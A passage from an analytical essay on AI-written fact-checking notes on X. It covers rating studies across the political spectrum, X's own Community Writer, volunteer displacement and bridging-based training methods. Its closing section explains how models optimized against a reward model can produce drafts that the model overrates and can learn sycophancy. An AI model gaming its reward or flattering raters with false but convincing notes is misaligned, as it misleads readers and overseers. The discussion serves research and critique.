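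Glauser points out in a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that public attitudes to AI fact-checking have been studied much less than attitudes to crowds and experts. Martel told Glauser that readers will probably trust community notes if the process behind them is transparent and reasonable. Martel also suggested combining the approaches, for example by having social media users rate the accuracy of AI fact-checks.

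There is some evidence that readers prefer fact-checks produced by people and AI together. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found in an experiment with 480 people that readers rated a fact-check's quality lower when it came from AI alone and higher when it came from both. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, offer a possible reason. Trust among their 291 participants depended on whether they saw a machine as more objective than a person or as lacking human judgment. Adding human reviewers might address the concern about judgment without losing the perceived objectivity.

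How a platform labels the combination may matter too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers trusted online comments labeled "Human" more than those labeled "AI", by 0.76 points. The label "Human+AI" closed 0.46 points of that gap, but "AI+Human" closed only 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

Human involvement could also bring back the distrust that an AI label avoids. In Chung's experiment, adding AI to a team of experts did not remove the partisan bias against the experts. A reader who resents fact-checkers may also resent an AI answer that fact-checkers have approved. Approval by people from both sides might avoid this, because each reader would know that some reviewers shared their viewpoint.

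### An experiment on cross-partisan approval

No published experiment appears to have tested that possibility by telling readers that an AI wrote an explanation and that people who usually disagree had approved it. The test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a set of AI-written notes that correct false posts favouring each party, and randomly change only the line that describes where the note came from:

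- an AI wrote the note;
- an AI wrote it, and other users rated it helpful;
- an AI wrote it, and users who usually disagree with one another rated it helpful.

The second version is needed because readers might value any human check, whether or not the reviewers hold different views. Every line would also be true if the notes had all been published on X. Other groups could see the same text credited to volunteers or professional fact-checkers, but the researchers would then have to mislead participants and explain the deception afterwards. Another version could name Grok, to test whether cross-partisan approval reduces the split between the parties.

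The researchers should measure belief and sharing in separate groups, as DeVerna and colleagues did, because asking people whether a claim is accurate can change what they are willing to share. They should also include some notes that passed the test but later turned out to be wrong. If the line about approval made readers more likely to believe those notes, that would be a drawback of the added trust.

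The experiment would need many participants. The largest gap between any two sources in Horne's study, between AI and the platform, was 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and Horne had about 410. Detecting a 0.12 difference between the gap among Democrats and the gap among Republicans would take roughly four times as many people. That would be expensive for a university, but X could reach enough people by changing one line under notes it already publishes.

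## How AI-written notes are rated across the political spectrum

Nobody has run that experiment on readers, but volunteers have been rating notes labeled as AI-written since September 2025. X publishes the ratings, so researchers can compare how people with different viewpoints rate notes by AI systems and by volunteers. The most detailed comparison is in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, for which Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. Both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had earlier written *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* with members of X's Community Notes team.

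### A field test of one AI writer

X gave the writer posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. The writer then worked in four steps:

1. **Research.** A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence. It also read the replies to see whether people were treating the post as a joke, and its instructions asked for sources from the left, centre and right.
2. **Triage.** OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note. It judged that 29.0% of posts did not, and it found too little evidence on another 6.9%.
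3. **Drafting.** GPT-5-mini wrote the note, using only the evidence from the first step.
4. **Checking.** Automatic checks rejected drafts with broken links, too many characters or opinionated wording.

The AI writer did not look up other notes on the post, so it wrote independently of the volunteers. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker left out notes by other AI writers and analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

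### Why the raw publication rates mislead

X published 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the comparison favors the volunteers, who can write a note as soon as a post appears. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

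X published AI and human notes at similar rates when the notes had had similar exposure. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, it published 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. Among notes submitted within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second comparison covers only 405 notes. Timing therefore seems to explain why human notes did better overall, but these comparisons do not show that AI notes do better than human ones.

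In their preferred comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged both the AI and human notes. They reran X's scoring algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The AI notes had a mean helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. After accounting for differences between posts, the AI notes' advantage was 0.019, small but statistically significant.

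In this recalculation, 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes passed, and the difference was not significant. Both rates were low because each note kept about eight ratings on average, and a note generally needs ten to appear.

This method cannot remove every effect of timing. Someone who had already read a good human note may have found the AI note redundant, or may have understood the AI note better. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0% of cases, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

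On X's own scores, the AI note beat the human note in 52.3% of all pairs. A post with five human notes supplies five pairs, so posts with more human notes count more in that figure. When Li and Bakker gave every post equal weight, the AI note won 46.4% of the time. These scores still reflect the volunteers' head start, so they may understate the AI notes' quality. However, a post needs only one good note, so beating an average human note is weak evidence that the AI writer is useful.

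### Where the AI advantage disappears

Li and Bakker divided raters by rater factor into left-leaning (below −0.15), right-leaning (above 0.15), and those in between. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

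On this basis, Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes receive more positive ratings across the political spectrum. That is true of the three averages, but the right-leaning group includes everyone from mild conservatives to those at the far end of the scale. Their regression uses each rater's exact position, and its results are less favourable to AI notes.

The regression predicts a rating from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), after allowing for differences between individual notes and raters. For a human note and a rater with factor f, the prediction is 0.785 − 0.015f − 0.175f². For an AI note, the model adds

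0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The first number is the AI advantage among raters at the exact centre. The second term increases the advantage on the left and reduces it on the right. The third reduces it towards both ends. Putting different values of f into the formulas gives these predicted ratings:

| Rater factor | Human note | AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
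| −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

The advantage of AI-written notes over human notes peaks slightly left of centre, at about f = −0.23. It falls to zero near −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right, and the model predicts that raters beyond those points prefer human notes. The paper reports that the advantage shrinks towards both ends, and faster on the right, but does not calculate where it becomes a disadvantage.

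The exact crossing points are uncertain because the formula fits the advantage to a smooth curve. Two other versions of the regression put the right-hand crossing at about 0.38 and 0.42. Another version uses the three groups instead of a curve and finds an advantage of 0.098 in the centre, 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right, which is probably too small to distinguish from zero. The right-leaning group's advantage is larger in the first table, at 5.7 points, partly because that table weights every note equally, while the regression gives more weight to notes with many ratings.

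AI notes can still do well under the bridging algorithm because a note's score depends mainly on its support at the middle of the scale. An advantage of 0.10 there can outweigh poor ratings on the far right. A published AI note may therefore be popular with moderates and the left but satisfy strong conservatives less than a typical human note would. This matters if the cross-partisan test is meant to reach people who distrust mainstream corrections.

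Li and Bakker did not test why the advantage leans left. The sources may contribute, since the AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and CNN more often than volunteers did, and many American conservatives distrust mainstream news outlets. The choice of posts could matter too. If the AI writer mostly corrected posts that favour the right, strong conservatives might have disliked the notes regardless of who wrote them. Comparing the ratings separately for posts by Republicans and Democrats would help separate these explanations.

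The AI label may also have influenced raters. The ratings therefore measure how people received labeled AI notes on X, which is what matters for the platform, but not how they would have rated the same text without the label.

### What raters liked and disliked

Raters gave at least one reason for 88.1% of their ratings. Li and Bakker compared the reasons for AI and human notes on the same posts. The first two rows below cover ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the other rows cover "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful".

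| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. Raters who had complaints were about as likely to call an AI note incorrect as a human one. Because AI notes drew fewer complaints, the overall share of raters who thought them wrong was probably a little lower. Even so, the AI writer's advantage appears to be mainly in sourcing and tone. Li and Bakker did not have the notes independently fact-checked, so the study cannot show that the AI notes were more accurate.

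The AI writer's sources look better by an outside measure. They averaged 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, compared with 3.21 for the volunteers' sources. But the site had rated only 57.9% of the AI writer's links and 38.4% of the volunteers'. Many of the unrated links led to social media. Volunteers cited X in 18.7% of their notes, often to show where a claim or image had come from, and Grok in 2.6%.

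The AI writer's most distinctive fault is writing notes that are "not needed." It often took a post too literally and corrected a joke or an opinion, despite instructions to look for signs of satire. R Street gives similar examples from other AI writers. In one, the writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a pop-culture joke.

The AI advantage also varied by subject. In the regression, it was 0.170 for health and medicine and 0.145 for conspiracy theories, where good sources are usually easy to find, and 0.113 for politics and elections. It was only 0.031 for AI-generated images and videos, which was not statistically significant. The AI writer had no special tools for detecting such images, and Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search.

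### Results for the whole platform

Li and Bakker tested one AI writer. For a descriptive analysis of all the AI writers on X, they refer readers to Gong and Wu's 2026 paper, *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes*. Purnell (2026) also studied the whole platform in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. Purnell's data cover 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464.

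In Purnell's comparison, X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, the reverse of the order in Li and Bakker's data, mainly because the AI and human notes were on different posts. Volunteers write about whatever they choose, including cryptocurrency spam and obscure posts that few raters will see, while AI writers receive posts that other users have already flagged. X published 18.0% of volunteers' notes on the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's sample, about twice the volunteers' average across the platform.

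A small part of the gap arises because AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes classified the post as not misleading. Even if X published none of those human notes, excluding them would raise the human publication rate only to about 10.9%.

Purnell also calculated a "verdict success rate", which counts only notes that reached a final status of helpful or not helpful. By this measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. Purnell treats the rate as a purer measure of quality because it leaves out notes that too few people rated. But it also leaves out notes that many people rated without reaching cross-partisan agreement. A writer could have a verdict success rate of 90% even if most of its notes ended this way.

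Purnell, writing for R Street, identifies 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and projects that 6,193 of them would appear if enough people rated them. This assumes that they would succeed at about the same rate as notes that reached a verdict. But Purnell counts 22,499 AI notes without a verdict, which implies that the algorithm's polarization filter had blocked about 15,500 of them. If the 7,040 notes were approved, rejected and deadlocked at the same rates as the others, about 26% would appear, or roughly 1,800. More ratings would still help, but much less than Purnell suggests.

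The raters' reasons match those in the smaller study. Raters said the note was not needed in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% on human notes. They chose "incorrect" at almost the same rate for both, 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes.

### The Community Writer's results

By June 2026, X's Community Writer dominated the AI notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes and run the writer, report that over four weeks it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. Its published notes received 55% of all views of published notes.

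These shares imply that notes from the Community Writer were about 1.6 times as likely to be published as notes from anyone else, and that it used about a quarter as many ratings per published note. Purnell had found a smaller advantage for AI writers in general, with 304 ratings per published note against 908 for volunteers.

The Community Writer saves raters' time partly by withdrawing notes that seem unlikely to pass based on their first ratings, sometimes after only three. As a result, many bad drafts never receive a formal "not helpful" verdict. If AI writers were already doing this during Purnell's study, their success rate among notes that received a verdict would overstate the quality of their drafts.

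Early notes have an advantage in collecting ratings, which once helped volunteers but now often helps X's AI. In Li and Bakker's study, most human notes came before the AI note on the same post. By June, the Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60% of the posts that both it and another writer covered.

The table brings together the different publication rates.

| Source | Notes or posts counted | AI | Human |
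|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | All notes on one AI writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on those posts with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Purnell | All notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell | Only notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Miller and colleagues | Posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note, by main feed | 7.9–10.5% | – |
| Miller and colleagues | Notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict | – | 10.4% |

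The Community Writer's rate in June was lower than the 18.0% that Purnell found for AI writers over the preceding autumn and winter. Its output had also grown, to about 40,000 notes in four weeks, compared with about 8,100 from all AI writers in February. A writer that covers more posts will include some that fewer people see or care about. Deleted notes may also be counted differently in the figures, so the lower rate does not prove that AI notes got worse.

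Miller and colleagues have an interest in the Community Writer's success, and they acknowledge that they did not control for differences in cost or in the posts that writers could reach. X's data are public, so others can check the main results. The paper does not break down the Community Writer's ratings by rater factor, so it is unclear whether Li and Bakker's finding that the AI advantage disappears on the right applies to the Community Writer, which now writes most published notes.

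### Who runs the AI writers

AI quickly became a major source of Community Notes on X. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reported in November 2025 that one of the eight AI accounts then active had become the top contributor. By May 2026, AI's share of published notes averaged 53.6% over a week, after a peak of 58.84% on 5 May, according to Indicator's tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. That share includes collaborative notes.

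Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The article described the accounts' operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

That description was largely wrong. In October 2026, DiResta reported that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated Community Notes. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and its published code lists them. DiResta (2026) wrote in *Briefing* that X had handed fact-checking to the crowd and then taken over the crowd's role.

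The discovery weakens one of Purnell's policy arguments. Purnell wants the federal government to override state AI laws, partly because the most productive AI writers supposedly belonged to small operators who could not afford to comply. Yet the same study acknowledges that it could not determine who ran the accounts. If X's accounts were already the most productive by March, Purnell misjudged who would bear the cost of complying.

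Human raters can still reject anything the Community Writer submits. The writer must also meet the same entry requirements as outside AI writers, and anyone can inspect its software. But raters can only approve or reject the drafts they are given. By building the largest writer, X gained a great deal of influence over which posts receive a draft, how soon, and which facts and sources the draft contains.

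This influence is sensitive because X's owner, Elon Musk, often spreads political claims that need correcting. These sources contain no evidence that the Community Writer avoids Musk's posts or favours one party. Researchers could test for such a bias by comparing how often the writer covers each party's misleading posts when those posts attracted similar numbers of note requests.

Concentration also carries risks other than bias. If one system writes half of the published notes, a single flaw in its search tools or judgment can affect thousands of posts. Volunteers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A technical failure or a change in company policy could also suddenly remove a large share of new notes.

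Independent AI note writers offer some protection, and several people have built them. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes one, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation, that wrote the first AI note raters approved. According to R Street, Young's first version produced too many poor notes and improved with a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan publishes each step a bot takes as it looks for evidence.

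DiResta's bot focuses on American elections. It monitors requests for notes, searches for evidence and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check each other's output. DiResta still approves each note before submission because the system is at an early stage. One of its notes addressed a false rumour that James Talarico, a candidate in Texas, had entered a mental institution.

DiResta found that routine questions, such as when polling places close, are fairly easy for the bot to answer. A new rumour about a ballot worker in a video is much harder, because even a bot with a better language model has little to retrieve until someone with local knowledge finds out what happened and publishes it. During the 2020 election, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA did this on a website called Rumor Control.

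Independent operators also face costs that X can more easily afford. Election officials often post explanations on X, but DiResta would have to pay for access to X's data or for Grok before the bot could read them reliably. Li and Bakker chose Grok for their research step partly because it could search X, and their budget for AI models limited how many notes they could test. An outside writer may therefore depend on X for both the posts it checks and some of its evidence.

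### Whether AI notes displace volunteers

Miller and colleagues describe AI and human writers as complementary. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a published note had only AI-written notes, 30% had only human-written notes, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another.

That may have happened on some posts, but on others no volunteer may ever have considered writing a note. The 42% includes both posts where the AI saved a volunteer work or took their place and posts where it supplied a note no one else would have written, so it does not show how many would have gone without one. X could measure this by withholding its AI drafts from a random sample of posts and counting the notes volunteers write there.

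The total number of notes is a better indication of displacement. Volunteers wrote between 60,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to February 2026, while monthly AI output rose from 93 to 8,109. Purnell's figure for March is lower, at 54,433, but the data don't cover the whole month, and the daily rate was close to February's. Purnell reasonably concludes that AI writers were not displacing people during this period.

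AI notes were still a small minority then. By June they were not, and Miller and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much volunteers were still writing. If the Community Writer's roughly 40,000 submissions made up 41% of the total, everyone else wrote about 58,000 notes in four weeks, or about 2,100 a day, though some of those came from other AI writers. Volunteers had written about 2,000 a day in late 2025 and almost 2,500 a day in February, so their output may have dropped since its winter peak but had not collapsed.

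A similar calculation suggests that most of the published AI notes added to the total rather than replacing other writers' notes. Published notes rose 86.0%, so for every 100 before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them, it wrote 97 and everyone else wrote 89. AI notes may have displaced some of the others, which fell from 100 to 89, but volunteers' success rate was already declining before AI writers joined.

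Volunteers still cover posts that AI writers miss. When Li and Bakker's AI writer declined to write notes because it lacked evidence, volunteers went on to write notes on 45.1% of those posts, and 12.2% received a published human note. Among the sports posts in this group, 94% had a human note. Li and colleagues point out that volunteers are good at breaking news and specialist subjects and have found new uses for notes, such as flagging scams and crediting the original creators of copied posts.

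These strengths will last only if people keep contributing. Volunteers whose first note appears are slightly more likely to write another, so newcomers could gradually become discouraged if AI-written notes appear instead of theirs. Experienced contributors may react differently. Keith Coleman told Indicator that frequent users of Community Notes appreciate the AI writers and have asked for features for them, although his role at X gives him a reason to emphasise their support.

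The pressure on raters may be more serious than the competition among writers. As Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* points out, AI accounts can write notes but cannot rate them, so each new draft adds to the volunteers' work. During Purnell's study, raters marked AI notes as "not needed" 277,282 times. At Purnell's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, those ratings took about 6,900 hours.

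## Training AI writers on cross-partisan ratings

An AI writer would waste less of the volunteers' time if it learned from their earlier ratings which notes they find helpful. X already trains one of its writing models this way. The same training could improve AI replies that no volunteer will rate. But it teaches a model to write what raters approve of, which sometimes includes mistakes.

### From human feedback to community feedback

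Developers usually adapt a language model to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) divides into two steps. First, people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to predicting a customer's star rating from the text of the review. Second, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its earlier version.

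Ordinary RLHF assumes that the people who compare answers share the same preferences. If most of them share a viewpoint, the reward model learns that viewpoint's preferences and passes them on to the language model. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), proposed by Li and colleagues, is meant to avoid this. Its reward model predicts ratings separately for each kind of rater, and the reward is the helpfulness score those ratings would produce.

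Li and colleagues report no results from training a model this way. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, "reinforcement learning from community feedback", for a different method, which trains a model on how often scientists cite a paper and involves no bridging.

### An example with two drafts

Suppose the reward model simulates a jury of ten raters, with six on the left (−1 on the viewpoint scale), two in the centre (0) and two on the right (+1). For a right-leaning rater, the model gives Draft A a 15% chance of "helpful" (1), a 20% chance of "somewhat helpful" (0.5) and a 65% chance of "not helpful" (0), so the expected rating is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The table shows invented ratings for both drafts.

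| | Left (six raters) | Centre (two) | Right (two) | Average approval | Bridging reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Draft B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As in the earlier example with two notes, the bridging reward is the height of the fitted line at viewpoint zero. Draft A has the higher average approval because six of the ten raters love it, but Draft B has the higher bridging reward.

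The two rewards differ only because the jury leans left. With three raters on the left, four in the centre and three on the right, average approval would be 0.60 for Draft A and 0.70 for Draft B, the same as the bridging rewards. In this simplified version, the bridging reward removes the advantage of pleasing the larger camp, and a developer could get the same result by balancing the jury.

The bridging reward also doesn't protect the least satisfied group. A Draft C rated 1.00 by the left, 0.75 by the centre and 0.50 by the right would earn 0.75 and beat Draft B, even though the right likes Draft C less. A developer who cared most about the least satisfied group could use the lowest group rating as the reward instead, and Draft B would win.

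### Writing statements that opponents accept

Researchers at Google's DeepMind had already built systems that write for people who disagree. These systems generate several drafts, predict what each person will think of them and pick the draft with the best combined prediction. RLCF would instead use such predictions to train the model that writes the drafts.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups, to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a group's opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the highest average predicted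 agreement.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the chosen statements to those from models that had only received instructions. They also preferred the best AI statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. In 40.8% of rounds where the group had started out divided, a candidate statement won at least some agreement from every member. The statements' appeal depended partly on whose opinions went into them, as people whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed with the result less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale.

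Bakker and colleagues also compared ways of combining the predictions, including the average and the lowest individual score, and found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with the selected statements. They point out that statements chosen for their average score already took minority views into account. When the group is small and the drafts are already conciliatory, the formula may therefore matter less than the example above suggests. Community Notes has a much larger and more lopsided group of raters, so the result may not apply there.

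Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added a round of criticism from participants. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It drafts statements from the group's opinions, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses those rankings to simulate an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised set.

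In one experiment, 75 groups chose between a statement by the machine and one by a group member. The researchers had trained that member as a mediator and promised them a bonus if their statement won. The machine's statement won 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers accounted for length.

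The process also brought people closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points after the groups used the machine, but did not change when people only read one another's opinions. The statements also reflected minority views, which made up 29% of opinions and received a weight of about 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

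These experiments concerned policy, where a compromise can be a good answer. Community Notes mostly deals with facts, and a statement halfway between a truth and a falsehood is still wrong. For example, a note saying that Spencer Pratt's vote total "raised questions on both sides" might have offended nobody, but it would have left out the fact that Pratt did receive votes. Neither DeepMind team trained its system to be accurate, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can produce an ill-informed statement if the opinions it draws on are ill-informed.

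*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. Some critics reject consensus as a target. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves.

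### Supernotes

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) brought the approach to Community Notes with a system that combines several unpublished notes on a post into one. For example, one post said Joe Biden would cancel medical debt if reelected. One volunteer had written that presidents lack this power, citing the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans, and another had written that the administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports. The combined note included both points.

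OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidate notes for each post from different selections of the existing notes. A neural network trained on 2.1 million public ratings then predicts how a jury of real raters would judge each candidate. The network represents each rater with only two numbers, one for viewpoint and one for leniency. The system samples each juror's rating from the predicted probabilities, because always picking the most likely rating produced too many "helpful" votes. It then scores the simulated ratings with the Community Notes algorithm and keeps the best candidate.

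On past posts, the simulated jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would. It succeeded 76% of the time when choosing between two notes and 49% of the time when choosing among more than three.

De and colleagues then asked 42 Americans, split evenly between left and right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without telling them which was which. The participants chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. The Supernotes' average rating was 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the existing notes' was 0.58. When the researchers ran the ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, the Supernotes' average helpfulness score was 0.32 and the existing notes' was 0.24, both below the 0.40 needed for publication.

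In a follow-up, 20 people compared the Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts from the same set of candidates. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury improves the result. This margin is smaller than the one over volunteers' notes, which suggests that much of the Supernotes' advantage over those notes comes from combining several notes in clear prose.

The sample favoured the Supernotes somewhat, because the researchers used only posts for which the simulated jury had already scored the Supernote above the best existing note. They also measured helpfulness without checking whether the notes were true. In the medical debt example, whether a ruling on student loans settles the matter is a legal judgment, and combining the notes repeats that judgment without testing it.

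### What X has trained

The Community Writer uses two writing models, Grok 4.20 and a custom version called CN Grok. Grok 4.20 follows long, detailed instructions, while CN Grok needs only brief ones because X trained it specifically to research and write notes. CN Grok receives the post, a short description of a good note and a list of sources that users suggested, and it can decline to write a note.

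Miller and colleagues disclose little about the training. They say it uses Community Notes data, including "what people previously found helpful", and aims to improve the model's research, judgment and presentation. X has released the writer's instructions and the training code for some of its smaller models. But the paper does not state whether CN Grok's training used reinforcement learning, what exactly it rewarded, how much data it used or whether it included any test of accuracy.

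The paper also does not state whether the training took raters' viewpoints into account. If X trained CN Grok on which notes were published, the training signal already reflects cross-partisan agreement. If X used the plain share of "helpful" ratings, the model may have learned to write more like Draft A. Three of the people who proposed RLCF also worked on the Community Writer, so CN Grok may well follow their proposal, but this is a guess.

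X could easily find out how much the training helps. When drafts from both models pass the writer's filters, the writer submits CN Grok's note and, on a random 10% of posts, can also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing these pairs would show which model's notes raters prefer, but the paper does not report the comparison.

Developers outside X may struggle to copy the method. Li and colleagues describe the public notes and ratings as a unique testbed for new training methods, but according to Miller and colleagues, X forbids the use of its content or developer interface to train "a foundation or frontier model". X therefore seems to be the only company that can train a leading language model on the full set of notes and ratings, although university researchers, including the Supernotes team, have trained small models to predict ratings.

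The closest published work from 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, rewards political balance without using human raters. An AI judge places each response on a five-point scale from one political slant to the other. A balanced response earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. The judge also awards up to 3 points for helpfulness, which should discourage answers that are balanced but empty. This is cheaper than collecting ratings, but it rewards what one AI model rates as balanced, which people on either side may dispute.

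### Revising notes in response to ratings

X's collaborative notes, which Grok rewrites in response to volunteers, use feedback more directly. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers every collaborative note from the feature's first three months, with 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

Of the suggestions, 40.1% challenged a claim, 21.4% were about whether the post needed a note and 15.7% asked for more context. Nearly half could not be verified because they contained no link or checkable statement. The system was most likely to adopt criticism of sources (37.7%) and editorial changes (31.3%). It adopted only 1.2% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgment.

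On average, both the final and the best version of a note scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first draft, and notes with seven or more versions gained the most. Some of this gain would probably have occurred even if the notes hadn't improved. The best of several imprecise scores will usually be higher than the first. The system is also more likely to replace notes that were rated badly, and a note that scored badly partly by chance will tend to do better with the next group of raters even if its text hardly changes.

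Despite these gains, very few collaborative notes reached the public.

| | Collaborative notes | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Average number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

It is unclear whether the 1.8% is a share of whole notes or of separate versions. If it is a share of versions, about 345 versions were published, covering at most 3.3% of the posts, which is still well below the other two rates.

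The main problem is a shortage of ratings. The typical collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, about half of what a note generally needs. X treats each new version as a new note, so the rating count restarts at zero. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth.

De and colleagues suspect that some volunteers dislike working on AI drafts, and that others feel they are expected to write suggestions as well as rate. The posts may also be part of the explanation. Nobody had proposed any other kind of note on 76.5% of them, which could mean that few contributors saw them. If so, an ordinary note might not have done much better.

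The volunteers who do take part are also more active and more polarized than people who rate other notes. They had cast 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for the other group. When a suggestion came from someone near either end of the viewpoint scale, the next version improved less.

De and colleagues recommend carrying ratings over from one version to the next. The system could use the change in opinion among people who rate both versions to adjust everyone else's earlier ratings. They also suggest notifying earlier raters about new versions and making clear that written suggestions are optional.

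### When a high score stops meaning a good note

Every reward model makes mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring draft tends to pick one the model overrates. Suppose 100 drafts all have a true helpfulness score of 0.30, but the predictions are typically off by about 0.05 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest prediction will be about 0.43 on average. That draft appears to clear the 0.40 threshold but is no better than the other 99. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the writing model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

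The Supernotes experiment may show this effect. Every Supernote had a predicted score above 0.40, but the average score from real participants was 0.32. One possible reason is that the drafts were overrated. Another is that each note received only about five ratings, and the algorithm pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings.

Human raters can correct this kind of error by rejecting the draft, but they offer less protection against a false note that they find convincing. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) warns that models trained on people's preferences can reward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. A bridging reward reduces the incentive to flatter one side, but a false note can still earn the full reward if both sides believe it.

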